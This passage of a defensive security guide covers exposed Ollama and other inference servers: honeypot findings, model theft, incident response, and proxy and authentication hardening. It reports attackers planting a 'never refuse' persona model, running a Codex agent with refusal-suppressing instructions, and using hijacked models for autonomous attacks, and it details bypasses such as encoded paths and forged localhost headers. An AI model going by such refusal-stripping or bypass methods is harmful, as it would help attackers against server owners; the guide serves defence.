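| Looking for passwords and configuration files | 7.5% | 1,362 |
| Attacks on other software | 6.4% | 1,427 |
| Using a model without permission | 5.8% | 630 |
| Tampering with models or administration | 0.7% | 342 |

Tampering made up about 3,000 requests, from 3% of the addresses. This small share is consistent with Rapid7 finding traces of tampering on more than half of the exposed servers, because one person with a script can visit all of them.

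About 40 requests tried to build models with names like `probe_read` from system files, such as the one that stores password hashes. Similar requests probably also produced some of the encoded paths in Rapid7's data. Other requests tried to make the decoys connect to callback services, which record incoming connections. Three senders tried to scan the internal network through the download endpoint.

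Zenity Labs saw the same combination of downloads and callbacks on its own honeypots over three weeks in spring 2026, so the method is not limited to one set of honeypots or one month.

Lenhard thought the most novel attacks were attempts to swap the model behind a server. One campaign tried to save a "never refuse" persona as a new model, perhaps so its operators could return later and use a model without the usual refusals.

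ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* reports that the security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 honeypot sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, mainly reconnaissance. But GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* argues that people who send some 80,000 requests to map AI servers probably intend to use what they find.

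### Stolen computing time is better documented than stolen models

In May 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for using stolen cloud credentials to run paid AI models at the victim's expense. Sysdig calculated a worst-case loss of $46,000 per day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

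Those bills came from paid cloud services. A stranger who runs an open model on someone else's Ollama server slows it for everyone else and uses the owner's electricity, which usually costs much less. A large bill is more likely if the server is signed in.

Attackers also use the stolen computing time for further attacks. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who used the lab's Ollama and LiteLLM decoys between March and May 2026. Two ran Strix and HexStrike AI, programs that search for security holes autonomously, and the third ran a Codex agent with instructions meant to suppress refusals. In October, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reported on an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

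SentinelOne considers tool calling the most serious risk because more than 48% of the hosts it observed advertise this ability. However, Ollama's chat endpoint returns the model's tool calls to the program that sent the prompt, and that program controls whether they run. A stranger who connects directly to Ollama therefore doesn't get access to the owner's tools. The danger is greater when the exposed service is a complete agent or a document search system that runs tools itself.

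None of these scans or honeypot reports describes a confirmed theft of a model through push. Researchers, including NCC Group in 2024 and Cyera in 2026, have demonstrated the technique, so it almost certainly worked on the versions they tested.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that thefts don't happen. A scan of model lists can't detect an upload, and a thief can delete the extra name afterwards. Honeypots rarely hold a model worth stealing. An owner who doesn't record outbound traffic may never notice a theft, and a company that does notice has little reason to disclose it.

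Theft through push is probably rarer than theft of computing time, because almost every exposed server can be used for computing time but only some have a private model or private instructions. The most common model families in SentinelOne's data were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, which anyone can download.

### Checking a server for traces

An owner should first find out whether outsiders could reach the server, and for how long. Attackers found Lenhard's decoys quickly, so it is sensible to assume that someone has visited a server that was public for more than a day or two.

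The next step is to list the models on the server itself. The second command is for a Docker container named `ollama`:

```bash
ollama list
docker exec ollama ollama list
```

The owner then compares the result with what the team installed, which is much easier with a record of approved names and hashes. Nobody should run an unknown model or open an address that appears in its name.

| Sign | What it may mean | Possible harmless cause |
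|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar host, tunnel domain or IP address in a model's name | A download from a stranger, or a copy made for a push | A colleague uses another registry |
| `beacon`, `verify`, `probe`, `pwn` or the server's own IP address in a name | Someone tested whether the server obeys | A colleague's test |
| Familiar name with a new hash | Someone replaced the model | An update or a rebuild |
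| Name of a commercial model such as `gpt-4o` | A renamed small model | A program that expects this name |
| Cloud model that nobody added | Someone tried to use the owner's account | A colleague tried it |
| Management requests from an unfamiliar address | A stranger managed the server | A new device or VPN address |
| Large upload to an unfamiliar host | Someone copied a model out | A backup |

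If a model's name contains an unfamiliar host, the shortened hash in the ID column of `ollama list` can help explain the entry. If the hash matches one of the owner's models, the entry is a copy of that model under a new name, which suggests that someone was preparing to push it. An unknown hash with an unfamiliar size suggests a download. A variant built from the owner's model would have a new hash but almost the same size. The list also shows when each entry last changed, so the owner knows where to start in the logs.

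In the proxy's log, requests to the create, copy, delete, pull, push and blob endpoints matter most. GreyNoise also recommends watching for rapid requests to several model endpoints and for simple test questions, such as how many states the United States has. Lenhard saw a riddle about a farmer's sheep whose numbers changed each time, so searching for the exact text of known questions will miss some. A log that records only addresses and endpoints won't contain the questions.

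LeakIX says Ollama doesn't log requests by default and advises owners to log them at the proxy. The server's own log is still worth checking, because logs that users post in bug reports often contain a line for each request with the caller's address and the endpoint. If the server runs behind a proxy or in a container, that address may be the proxy's or Docker's rather than the caller's.

Network records can show activity missing from the server's log, such as a connection to an unknown registry or a lookup of a callback service's domain. If the server is signed in to Ollama, the owner should also check the account for unrecognised usage.

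A model list with no unfamiliar entries is weak evidence that strangers haven't used the server. A stranger can delete an entry as easily as create one, and someone who only chatted with a model wouldn't have added any. Good network records that cover the whole period of exposure are better evidence, but many owners won't have them.

### What to do after finding a trace

The owner should first ask colleagues about the entry, since many odd names turn out to be somebody's experiment. If nobody can explain it, Rapid7 advises treating the server as compromised. Cornelißen recommends an order of steps that works for most cases:

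1. Cut off access and preserve the evidence. The owner disconnects the server from the network, preferably without switching it off, because a shutdown erases whatever is in memory. In a company, the security team should take part from here on. Someone then saves the model list, the logs and if possible a copy of the disk before anyone deletes anything. Restarting Ollama can also destroy evidence, because by default it removes files that no model uses when it starts.

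2. Replace the secrets. This includes every password, key and token in environment variables, service settings and other files that the server could read. The owner should do it from a clean device, and only after cutting off access, since an intruder could otherwise read the new secrets too. On a cloud machine, it also makes sense to check whether anyone used the machine's own cloud permissions from elsewhere.

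3. Revoke the server's key. If the server was signed in, the owner removes its key in the settings on ollama.com and looks for unfamiliar usage. Models that the owner has published need a check as well, because an intruder could have replaced one. People who downloaded a replaced model need a warning.

4. Rebuild the server. Deleting the strange model isn't enough, because the intruder may have changed something else. The owner should install the system afresh, get the models from a trusted source or an old backup, and review the old configuration before reusing it. Copying it unread could reopen the same port.

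5. Inspect connected systems. These may include document search, shared code and any agent that used the server's models. Cyera advises owners to treat all data that passed through such tools as potentially disclosed if the server was exposed to the Bleeding Llama flaw. If someone had replaced a model, a person should also review the code and commands that agents produced with it.

If a breach involves personal data, the organisation may have to report it under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, generally within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The data protection officer should therefore hear about a possible leak at once, even if the investigation has barely started.

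## Model-management controls built into other inference servers

An owner who has to rebuild a server can also choose different software. TorchServe and NVIDIA Triton serve many kinds of AI model in production, while vLLM is built for serving large language models to many simultaneous users. llama.cpp includes a small server, `llama-server`, that runs GGUF files.

None of these four servers has a documented endpoint that sends a stored model to another machine. All four can add or switch models while running, but only if the operator starts them in a mode that allows it. The vLLM and `llama-server` rows describe releases from 2025. Newer versions may differ, and their `--help` output lists the current options.

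| Server | What callers can add or load at run time | On by default? | Default ports and address | Credential | Can send a model out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Any model, by upload or download | Yes | 11434 for everything, on `127.0.0.1` (`0.0.0.0` in the container image) | Not available | Yes, by push |
| TorchServe, from 0.11.1 | Models from a web address or the server's disk | No | 8081 and 7071 for management, 8080 and 7070 for inference, on `127.0.0.1` | Required | No |
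| Triton | Models in the server's model folder, or model files sent in the load request | No | 8000 and 8001 for everything, on all addresses | Optional | No |
| vLLM | Adapters | No | 8000 for everything, on all addresses | Optional | No |
| `llama-server` | Models already on the server's disk | No | 8080 for everything, on `127.0.0.1` | Optional | No |

The last column makes TorchServe and Triton look safer than they are, because their models can include program code. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* warns that this code can use the files, credentials and network access of the process that runs it, and that Triton doesn't sandbox it. A stranger who can add a model to either server doesn't need a push endpoint, because the new model's code can read the other models and upload them.

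### TorchServe after ShellTorch

TorchServe, which Amazon and Meta jointly maintained, runs models built with the machine learning framework PyTorch. In October 2023, Oligo Security disclosed a chain of flaws in TorchServe under the name ShellTorch.

TorchServe's default configuration, including the one in the Docker image, opened the management port on `0.0.0.0` without a login, although the documentation said that only programs on the same machine could reach it. A caller could then tell the server to download and register a model from any web address, because the setting that restricts these addresses allowed all of them by default (CVE-2023-43654). Together, the open port and unrestricted downloads let a stranger run code on the server.

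Oligo cites a severity score of 9.8 for CVE-2023-43654, while OSV's *CVE-2023-43654* (2023) gives 10.0 on the assumption that the damage can spread beyond TorchServe. Oligo's article mentions "thousands" of vulnerable servers in one place and "tens of thousands" of exposed addresses in another, so its count is only rough. Amazon's and Google's container images had the same default.

Version 0.8.2 only added a warning about the permitted addresses. Meta corrected the default management address on 2 October 2023, but the correction didn't cover gRPC, another protocol for calling a program across a network, which TorchServe also uses to offer its management functions. AWS's *Issue with PyTorch TorchServe* (2024) reports that versions 0.3.0 to 0.10.0 opened both gRPC ports on all addresses when people ran TorchServe without Docker. An owner who followed Oligo's advice and restricted port 8081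 could therefore still have an open management port at 7071.

The security company Kroll discovered the gRPC problem and a flaw in how TorchServe handled download addresses containing "..". Version 0.11.0 fixed both. According to PyTorch's release notes, version 0.11.1, released on 18 July 2024, changed the defaults for both HTTP and gRPC so that callers can no longer register or delete models once the server is running, and every API request needs a token.

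When model registration is off, TorchServe loads only the models named at startup. PyTorch's *Model API Control* shows a later registration request failing with a "method not allowed" error. Owners can turn registration back on with `--enable-model-api` or a line in the configuration file. The command-line option can't turn registration off, so a forgotten line in the file keeps it on after every restart. Setting an environment variable to turn it off also has no effect unless the file contains `enable_envvars_config=true`.

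The documentation is partly out of date. PyTorch's *Advanced configuration* still states that TorchServe has no authentication of its own, a sentence that Kroll traces to an earlier version. The same page says that TorchServe accepts models from all addresses by default, whereas Kroll says that 0.11.1 blocks remote models until the owner lists permitted sources. It is safer to set everything explicitly:

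```properties
management_address=http://127.0.0.1:8081
grpc_management_address=127.0.0.1
enable_model_api=false
disable_token_authorization=false
allowed_urls=https://models[.]example[.]org/lab/.*
```

The last line matters only if someone enables registration. It is a regular expression, in which a plain dot matches any character, so each dot is in brackets to match only a literal dot. PyTorch's documentation example permits everything under `https://s3.amazonaws.com/`, a shared address for Amazon's file storage. An attacker can rent storage there too, so owners should name their own storage folder, as Kroll's example does.

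TorchServe now has the strictest defaults of the five servers, but nobody maintains it. PyTorch warns in its README that no more bug fixes or security patches are planned. The repository is archived, and Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to 6 August 2025. TorchServe is therefore a poor choice for a new server, and existing installations are worth planning to replace, since strict defaults don't fix flaws that researchers find later.

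### Triton's control modes and restricted endpoints

Triton normally loads models from a folder called the model repository. NVIDIA's *Model Management* describes three values for the `--model-control-mode` option, which determines what happens when someone wants to change the loaded models:

- `none` is the default. Triton tries to load every model in the folder at startup, ignores later changes to the folder and rejects requests to load or unload models.
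- `explicit` lets callers load and unload models through the API. A load request can name a model in the folder or supply the files of a new one. At startup, Triton loads only the models that the owner has named.
- `poll` makes Triton check the folder regularly and load whatever has changed. It still rejects load and unload requests.

NVIDIA advises against `poll` in production because Triton might read a model while someone is still copying its files. The mode also makes security depend on who can write to the model folder. If the folder is on a shared network drive, anyone who can write to that drive can change what the server runs, even if the API is restricted.

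NVIDIA warns that both `explicit` and `poll` can lead to arbitrary code execution, and recommends `none` unless the owner needs to change models while the server runs. Past flaws support this advice. OSV's *CVE-2023-31036* (2024) describes a path flaw in the load API that affected only servers in `explicit` mode. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-23316* (2025) describes a flaw with a severity score of 9.8 that let an attacker without a login run code by altering a model's name in a management request.

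Triton's authentication is optional for most endpoints and off by default, as Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) notes. Owners can protect groups of endpoints with a shared secret, which the caller sends in a request header. NVIDIA's *Inference Protocols and APIs* labels this feature as beta. The owner has to set it separately for each protocol:

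```bash
tritonserver --model-repository=/models --model-control-mode=explicit \
  --http-restricted-api=model-repository,model-config,shared-memory,statistics,trace,logging:NAME=SECRET \
  --grpc-restricted-protocol=model-repository,model-config,shared-memory,statistics,trace,logging:NAME=SECRET
```

With these options, anyone who can connect can run a model, but only callers who know the secret can load one. If the owner restricts only HTTP, model loading stays open over gRPC on port 8001. NVIDIA's example omits the `logging` group, but the list above includes it because callers can use it to change the server's logging settings, which ordinary users have no reason to do.

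A shared secret is weaker than a personal login because everyone who manages models uses the same one. The owner can't tell from it who made a change, and can't revoke just one person's access. NVIDIA lists encryption options for gRPC but none for HTTP, so other people on the network may be able to read a secret sent over HTTP unless a proxy encrypts the connection.

### vLLM's adapters and llama.cpp's server

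vLLM normally serves one base model for as long as it runs. In the 2025 releases, setting the environment variable `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING` to true lets callers load and unload LoRA adapters, a compact kind of adapter. It is off by default. vLLM's documentation warns that using it in production is risky because it lets users take part in managing adapters. The server also logs a warning at startup that the feature is only for local development.

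An adapter contains much less than a complete TorchServe model, but it can still change the model's answers. If the research group's colleagues used vLLM to translate invoices, a stranger might load an adapter trained to alter account numbers. The stranger would also need to get the colleagues' application to request that adapter, because requests select an adapter by name.

vLLM can require an API key. The documentation of SkyPilot, a tool for running AI workloads in the cloud, starts vLLM on `0.0.0.0` with a key set through `--api-key`. In vLLM 0.10.0, the version in that example, the key protects only endpoints whose path begins with `/v1`. These include the adapter endpoints, but the same key also covers chat. A colleague who has a key for chatting can therefore load adapters too if the owner has enabled the feature.

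`llama-server` listens only on the local machine by default, can also listen on a Unix socket, and accepts an optional API key. Since December 2025, starting it without naming a model has put it in "router" mode, which lets callers switch between models already on the server's disk. A stranger could slow the server down by loading one large model after another, but loading a model doesn't send it anywhere.

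### A separate port for management

A separate management port lets an owner share inference without sharing management. The owner opens port 8080 to colleagues and keeps 8081 on the local machine. A simple firewall can enforce this because it only has to check port numbers. Ollama serves both inference and management on port 11434, a design Oligo criticised in 2024, so to separate them the owner needs a proxy that can inspect each request.

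The separation works only while the management port stays closed. In the ShellTorch vulnerabilities, TorchServe had a separate management port but opened it to everyone by default. An owner can make the same mistake with Docker by publishing both ports 8080 and 8081, perhaps because a tutorial lists both. Kroll recommends automated tests that raise an alarm if the management API becomes reachable from outside.

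Owners also have to know about every port. TorchServe has five, including one for metrics. Kroll points out that most people use HTTP or gRPC but rarely both. They may not think to protect the one they don't use.

llama.cpp has a similar problem with its RPC server, an optional program that spreads the work of running one model across several machines. It listens on port 50052 and has no authentication. In November 2026, VulnCheck disclosed CVE-2026-137567, a flaw in this program with a severity score of 9.8. As Faisal explains in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026), the RPC server skipped a memory check for some copy requests. Anyone who could reach the port could crash the server or possibly run code on it.

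An API key on `llama-server` doesn't protect against this flaw, because the RPC server is a separate program. Restricting the RPC server to `127.0.0.1` isn't practical because other machines have to connect to it, but the owner can use a firewall to admit only the machines that share the work. llama.cpp's documentation describes the RPC feature as "fragile and insecure" and warns against running it on an open network.

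The flaw affects builds b11450 to b12657, but only on machines that run the RPC server. Build b12658 fixes it. Faisal found no reports of attacks but noted that this was the third critical flaw in the component in about five weeks. Owners who don't need the RPC server should leave it off even after updating.

### Management switched off by default

Switching model management off protects an owner who has accidentally opened every port. A stranger who reaches a Triton server in `none` mode can still run its models but can't load another one. Switching management off also protects against people inside the organisation and against flaws that exist only in the management functions, such as CVE-2023-31036.

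With management off, the owner has to restart the server to add a model. This is a minor inconvenience for a company that serves the same three models for months, but a team that tries out several models a day will probably find it annoying and turn management on. Ollama is largely made for trying out models, and its own commands, such as `ollama pull`, would stop working if management were switched off.

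People who turn on model management for testing often have no reason to notice that it is still on, because the server works the same for everyone who chats with it. An owner can check by sending a load or registration request for a model that doesn't exist. If the server replies that the function is unavailable, management is off. An error about the missing model means that the server tried to carry out the request, so management is on.

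This default doesn't protect against flaws in the code that handles inference requests. Trail of Bits found the same unsafe memory handling there and in Triton's code for loading models. An attacker could therefore trigger a crash through the inference endpoint, which most owners have to keep open.

### A credential required by default

A required token can still protect a server after its port is opened to other machines, when a local-only address no longer does. Kroll argues that someone usually does open the port eventually, because models need expensive hardware and the applications that use them often run elsewhere.

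Kroll also says that inference servers have often gone without credential checks because these might slow down responses. This is a weak reason for leaving management endpoints open, since comparing a short token takes far less time than running a large language model, and owners rarely send management requests.

TorchServe creates separate keys for inference and management. PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API* suggests giving ordinary users only the inference key, so they can use models but not change them. Both keys expire after 60 minutes by default. A third key lets its holder replace the other two.

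Guessing a key is unrealistic. The sample keys have eight characters, apparently drawn from a set of 64, which gives about 281 trillion possible keys. At a thousand guesses per second, finding one would take about 4,500 years on average.

Reading the key is much easier, because TorchServe writes all three keys to `key_file.json` in the folder where the owner starts it. If that is a shared project folder, colleagues may be able to open the file, and a backup may copy it elsewhere. Code inside a model usually runs under the same account as the server, so it can probably read the file too. The 60-minute limit does little to stop someone who can keep reading the file, because TorchServe writes each new key there. Owners should start the server in a private folder that only its own account can read.

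If the owner types the secret for Triton or vLLM on the command line, other users of the machine can see it in the list of running programs on many Linux systems, and the shell may save it in its history. vLLM can read its key from the environment variable `VLLM_API_KEY` instead, though flaws such as Bleeding Llama in Ollama can leak environment variables too.

The simplest failure is turning the token check off, as all three quick-start commands for language models in TorchServe's README do with `--disable_token_auth`. PyTorch's *Management API* describes the token as required for every management request, but a server started with one of these commands accepts requests without it. The README's Docker command publishes only the inference port, which limits the damage. If the owner later publishes the management port, 8081, anyone who can connect to it can use the management functions that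 are still enabled, such as changing the number of worker processes, without a token.

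## Authentication and endpoint filtering in front of the server

Ollama has no way to distinguish between callers, so an owner who wants to share a model safely has to put another program, usually a reverse proxy, in front of the server. The proxy establishes who is calling, for example from a password or a key (authentication), and decides which endpoints that caller may use (authorisation).

Some published setups authenticate users but don't filter endpoints. ThingsBoard's setup guide *Local AI with Ollama* configures nginx as a proxy that requires a username and password and then forwards every path to port 11434. This keeps out strangers, but anyone with the password can delete models or push them to any registry, including a colleague who was given it only to chat or someone who stole it. The example also sends the password without encryption.

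### A policy for three kinds of caller

Suppose the research group's server has three kinds of caller. A web application translates documents, colleagues use chat windows and code editors, and an administrator looks after the models. The group could use this policy:

| Request | Application | Ordinary user | Administrator | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `POST /v1/chat/completions` | Yes | Yes | Yes | The application needs only this endpoint |
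| `POST /api/chat`, `/api/generate`, `/api/embed` | No | Yes | Yes | They only run models |
| `POST /v1/completions`, `/v1/embeddings`, `/v1/messages` | No | Yes | Yes | They only run models |
| `GET /api/tags`, `GET /v1/models` | No | Yes | Yes | Chat programs show a list of models |
| `POST /api/show` | No | No | Yes | The reply may contain system prompts |
| `GET /api/ps`, `GET /api/version` | No | No | Yes | The version helps an attacker choose a flaw |
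| `HEAD` and `POST /api/blobs/{digest}` | No | No | Yes | Uploads can fill the disk or carry a malicious file |
| `POST /api/create`, `POST /api/pull` | No | No | Yes | They add or replace models |
| `POST /api/copy` | No | No | Yes | It can replace a trusted model |
| `DELETE /api/delete` | No | No | Yes | It removes models |
| `POST /api/push` | No | No | No | The administrator can push from the machine itself |
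| Anything else | No | No | No | Future releases may add endpoints |

The Bleeding Llama attack starts with an upload, and a copy can give a model a name that includes an outside registry before a push.

Ollama's `/v1` endpoints accept requests in the OpenAI and Anthropic formats, so programs written for those companies' services also work with Ollama. If an owner protects only `/api`, strangers can still use `/v1` to run models on the owner's hardware. Protecting only `/v1` is worse, because all of Ollama's management endpoints are under `/api`.

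Owners of other servers should also check which endpoints a built-in key covers. Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* lists chat, completion and embedding endpoints that require the key, and the health checks `/health` and `/ping`, which don't. Leaving health checks open is usually fine, since they reveal little and monitoring programs depend on them.

Some chat programs may need an endpoint, such as `show` or `version`, but the policy blocks their access to it. The proxy logs the blocked request, and the owner can decide whether to allow it.

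An administrator who can log in to the machine over SSH can run Ollama commands there. Those requests go to the loopback address and bypass the proxy, so the proxy can refuse the management endpoints to everyone. For a small group this is probably the best policy, because nobody can then use a stolen proxy password to change a model.

A filter that checks only paths and methods doesn't check the model's name, which is in the request body. An ordinary user can therefore still choose any installed model, including a cloud model that runs on the owner's account. To limit each caller to particular models, the owner needs a gateway that reads the request body.

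### Why a deny list fails

A proxy with a deny list forwards every request except those on the list. This fails when the proxy and the server parse the same request differently, or when the list omits a variant of a blocked request that the server also accepts.

The blob endpoint's path ends in a different hash for each file, so a rule that blocks only the exact path `/api/blobs` doesn't block any uploads. A doubled slash, trailing slash or capital letter can also stop a path from matching a rule. Whether the altered request works depends on how the server handles it.

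Most of Ollama's management endpoints use `POST`, but deletion uses `DELETE`, so blocking only `POST` requests to management paths still lets clients delete models.

A URL can represent a character as a percent sign followed by its code, so `%70` means `p`. If a proxy blocks `/api/push` by comparing the raw text, `/api/%70ush` doesn't match and the proxy forwards it. The server then decodes the path and performs the push. nginx decodes paths before comparing them, but not every proxy does.

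With an allow list, the same differences usually lead to a refusal, because an unusual spelling matches nothing on the list. This nginx configuration shows one endpoint for ordinary users and one for administrators:

```nginx
server {
    listen 443 ssl;
    server_name models.example.org;
    ssl_certificate     /etc/nginx/tls/cert.pem;
    ssl_certificate_key /etc/nginx/tls/key.pem;

    auth_basic "Models";
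    proxy_buffering off;
    proxy_read_timeout 300s;

    location = /api/chat {
        auth_basic_user_file /etc/nginx/users;
        limit_except POST { deny all; }
        client_max_body_size 50m;
        proxy_pass http://127.0.0.1:11434/api/chat;
    }

    location = /api/create {
        auth_basic_user_file /etc/nginx/admins;
        limit_except POST { deny all; }
        proxy_pass http://127.0.0.1:11434/api/create;
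    }

    location / { return 403; }
}
```

Each endpoint has its own file of permitted usernames, so an ordinary user's password doesn't work for `create`. The administrator needs an entry in both files. Each `proxy_pass` line contains the full path, which nginx sends to Ollama regardless of how the caller wrote it, so the two programs can't read the path differently.

The buffering and timeout lines keep chat usable. *Ollama behind a reverse proxy with Caddy or Nginx for HTTPS streaming* advises against a proxy that holds back a streamed answer or ends a request because the model is slow to start. nginx also rejects request bodies above one megabyte by default, a limit that a chat with images can easily exceed. An owner debugging all this at once may be tempted to forward every endpoint, so it helps to get one working before adding the next.

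### Testing the policy

The owner can test management endpoints by sending requests with no body. Ollama has nothing to act on, so it changes nothing and should return an error. This test uses an ordinary user's login, which `curl -n` reads from a private file called `.netrc`:

```bash
for path in create copy pull push; do
  curl -n -s -o /dev/null -w "$path %{http_code}\n" \
    -X POST "https://models.example.org/api/$path"
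done
curl -n -s -o /dev/null -w "delete %{http_code}\n" \
  -X DELETE "https://models.example.org/api/delete"
```

A 401 or 403 response means the proxy refused the request. A 400 most likely means the request got through to Ollama, which rejected it because it had no body.

The owner should repeat the test with every role's login and without a login, then try the unusual spellings. The owner should also check that a chat request succeeds, because a proxy that refuses every request would pass all the other tests. The whole set is worth running again after each update of Ollama or the proxy.

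### Ways to establish who is calling

| Method | What it proves | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The caller has a secret | Issuing, storing and revoking keys |
| Single sign-on | A person has logged in to an account at the organisation | An identity service, a proxy that supports it, and separate credentials for programs |
| Mutual TLS | The caller holds the private key for a certificate the owner accepts | Issuing, installing and renewing certificates |
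| VPN membership | The request comes through a device on the private network | VPN software and an approved list of devices |

**API keys** suit applications because a program can send one without a person present. Each application and person should have a separate key, so that revoking one does not affect the others.

A leaked key that isn't revoked can let attackers in months later. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that in May the company behind LiteLLM, a gateway many companies use to reach AI models, accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. It removed the file but didn't revoke the key. In October, an attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code repositories and release a version containing malware. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was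 available.

Some client programs can't send a key. In JetBrains' support thread *AI Chat Ollama API Key*, a user whose company server required one found nowhere to enter it in the editor's Ollama settings. Adobe's *Ollama- LLM configuration field reference* states that its integration uses no key and leaves authentication to the host and network. An owner who adds a proxy should therefore check whether the programs people already use can send a credential. For those that can't, a VPN may be the only practical protection besides path filtering.

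**Single sign-on** lets people log in with their ordinary work account. When someone leaves the organisation, closing that account also ends their access to the models once any open session expires. OAuth2 Proxy and Pomerium are open-source proxies that provide single sign-on. It suits a chat page in a browser, but not scripts that run unattended, because they can't complete a login form.

**Mutual TLS** requires the client to prove its identity with a certificate, as the server already does in ordinary TLS. The private key stays on the client, so an attacker who reads the proxy's logs finds no credential to reuse. Someone must install a certificate on every client and replace it before it expires, so the method suits a few fixed applications better than colleagues' laptops.

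**VPN membership** identifies the caller least precisely, because the proxy can't tell apart the programs on an approved device. It is still useful as an outer layer because it stops strangers from reaching the proxy to try passwords. A VPN with API keys behind it is sensible for most small groups.

None of the four limits what a caller may do. The owner still has to connect each identity to a role.

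### Ports beside the proxy

A proxy protects only the traffic that passes through it. If Ollama's port, 11434, is also open to the network, a caller can connect to it directly and skip the login. Binding Ollama to loopback prevents this when the proxy and Ollama run directly on one machine. In a container setup, the owner can publish only the proxy's port, as in ThingsBoard's guide.

Larger systems often have ports that their owners don't know about. GPUStack, an open-source program that runs models across several GPU machines, has a worker program on each machine. VulnCheck's *GPUStack Unauthenticated Information Disclosure via Worker Endpoints* describes a flaw in versions up to 2.2.1 that let anyone who could reach a worker's port read its logs without a login, including users' prompts and the models' answers. A login on GPUStack's main address would not have blocked this access.

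A proxy or gateway can also let attackers in if its own authentication is off. *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported a flaw in Bifrost, another AI gateway, that let attackers run commands when the owner had disabled authentication for management. The makers fixed it in `transports/v2.1.0`.

A correctly configured proxy still needs updates. Netzwoche's *Kritische Nginx-Lücken bedrohen Schweizer Webserver* (2026) reported two critical nginx flaws in November that, under certain conditions, let attackers run code without a login. One had been in the program for more than ten years. Nearly 38,000 servers in Switzerland alone reported a version that might be vulnerable.

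### GPUStack and the trusted local caller

Some programs skip the login for requests from their own machine. This is unsafe when a proxy runs on the same machine, because the proxy opens a new connection for each request it forwards, which makes every visitor from the internet appear to be a local caller.

GPUStack had this problem. As Cornelißen (2026), in *GPUStack-Lücke macht Angreifer zum Admin*, explains, versions before 2.2.0 treated any request from localhost as coming from the built-in administrator unless the owner had changed a setting called `force_auth_localhost`. The flaw, CVE-2026-102895, has a severity score of 9.8. An attacker could use it in two ways:

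- If a proxy on the same machine forwarded requests to GPUStack's loopback address, an ordinary request was enough.
- Without such a proxy, the attacker could add a header, `X-GPUStack-Real-IP`, that gave the caller's address as `127.0.0.1`. GPUStack believed it.

An administrator could create API keys that worked from anywhere, read the credentials for connected cloud services, and run their own code by adding a custom inference backend. Attackers took remote control of a machine running version 2.1.1 by adding such backends.

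Suriq's *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (2026), an article by a security vendor, points out that removing the forged header at the proxy is only a partial fix. This doesn't stop an ordinary request that the owner's proxy forwards from the same machine, so an owner who can't update at once also has to set `force_auth_localhost=true`.

Cornelißen dates the fixed release to June, while Suriq dates the fix to the public advisory of 31 July. Either way, owners had at least 101 days before the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 9 November. CISA gave US federal agencies three days to respond. Lee (2026), in *Weekly Security Brief*, notes that the deadline applies only to those agencies but shows how urgent CISA considers the flaw.

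Version 2.2.0 fixes this flaw but is no longer a good version to upgrade to. Suriq recommends 2.2.2 because of a separate flaw in GPUStack's single sign-on, with a score of 9.1. Cornelißen recommends 2.3.0, which is safer because it also stops local users from reading a key they could use to make administrator tokens. Updating doesn't remove keys, accounts or backends that an intruder has already added, so owners of exposed installations have to look for those too.

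Other software has also mistaken remote requests for local ones. Vulners' *Neotoma* describes a program that could treat requests through a proxy as coming from its local development user. OSV's *GHSA-7cqv-qcq2-r765* (2025) covers 1Panel, which trusted the forwarding header `X-Forwarded-For` from any caller, so a stranger could get past its checks for local addresses. A backend should accept such headers only from a proxy it knows, and the proxy should overwrite whatever the caller sent. Even then, checking an address is less secure than requiring a credential.

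### The attacks on LiteLLM gateways

An AI gateway such as LiteLLM can do more than an ordinary proxy. It can give each team its own key and spending limit, and route requests to many models. But it holds the credentials for those models, which makes it a more attractive target than the inference server behind it.

In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an attack on a company's LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft was confident that the attackers got in through the exposed gateway, probably by combining two flaws. CVE-2026-42271 lets a caller with a valid key run commands through endpoints for testing connections to outside tools. CVE-2026-48710, in the web framework Starlette, lets a request with a manipulated Host header bypass authentication in some configurations.

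The attackers' code read the gateway's environment variables, which held keys for model providers, LiteLLM's master key and the password for its database. It then used that password to copy the stored model settings and the keys LiteLLM had issued to its users. The attackers also installed a cryptocurrency miner and added an SSH key so they could return.

According to the cloud security company Aviatrix, a key with few privileges was enough to exploit the command flaw on its own in LiteLLM versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6, so any ordinary user of such a gateway could have taken over the machine. An allow list in front of LiteLLM that admitted only chat requests would have blocked the test endpoints for everyone, including people with valid keys.

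Decoy servers run by Wiz also recorded attacks on LiteLLM, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (September 2026). In October, attackers slipped malware into version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM's own package, and this malware was also designed to steal credentials. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that it used a Python feature that runs code whenever Python starts.

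Microsoft recommends protecting a gateway as strictly as a company's most sensitive store of secrets. That means requiring a login for both the API and the administration pages, keeping management interfaces off the internet, and storing provider keys in a dedicated secret store instead of environment variables. A plain proxy is enough for sharing one Ollama server with a few colleagues, and it gives an attacker less to steal than a gateway with a database.

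### The dispute over a built-in login

Users have asked Ollama for authentication since October 2023, and its maintainers have repeatedly declined. LeakIX lists the main requests. The first was for an API key, and the user was advised to use nginx. In September 2024, a contributor submitted working code for username and password authentication. Ollama's co-founder Jeffrey Morgan rejected it and suggested using a proxy "for the time being". Several later submissions stalled or got the same answer.

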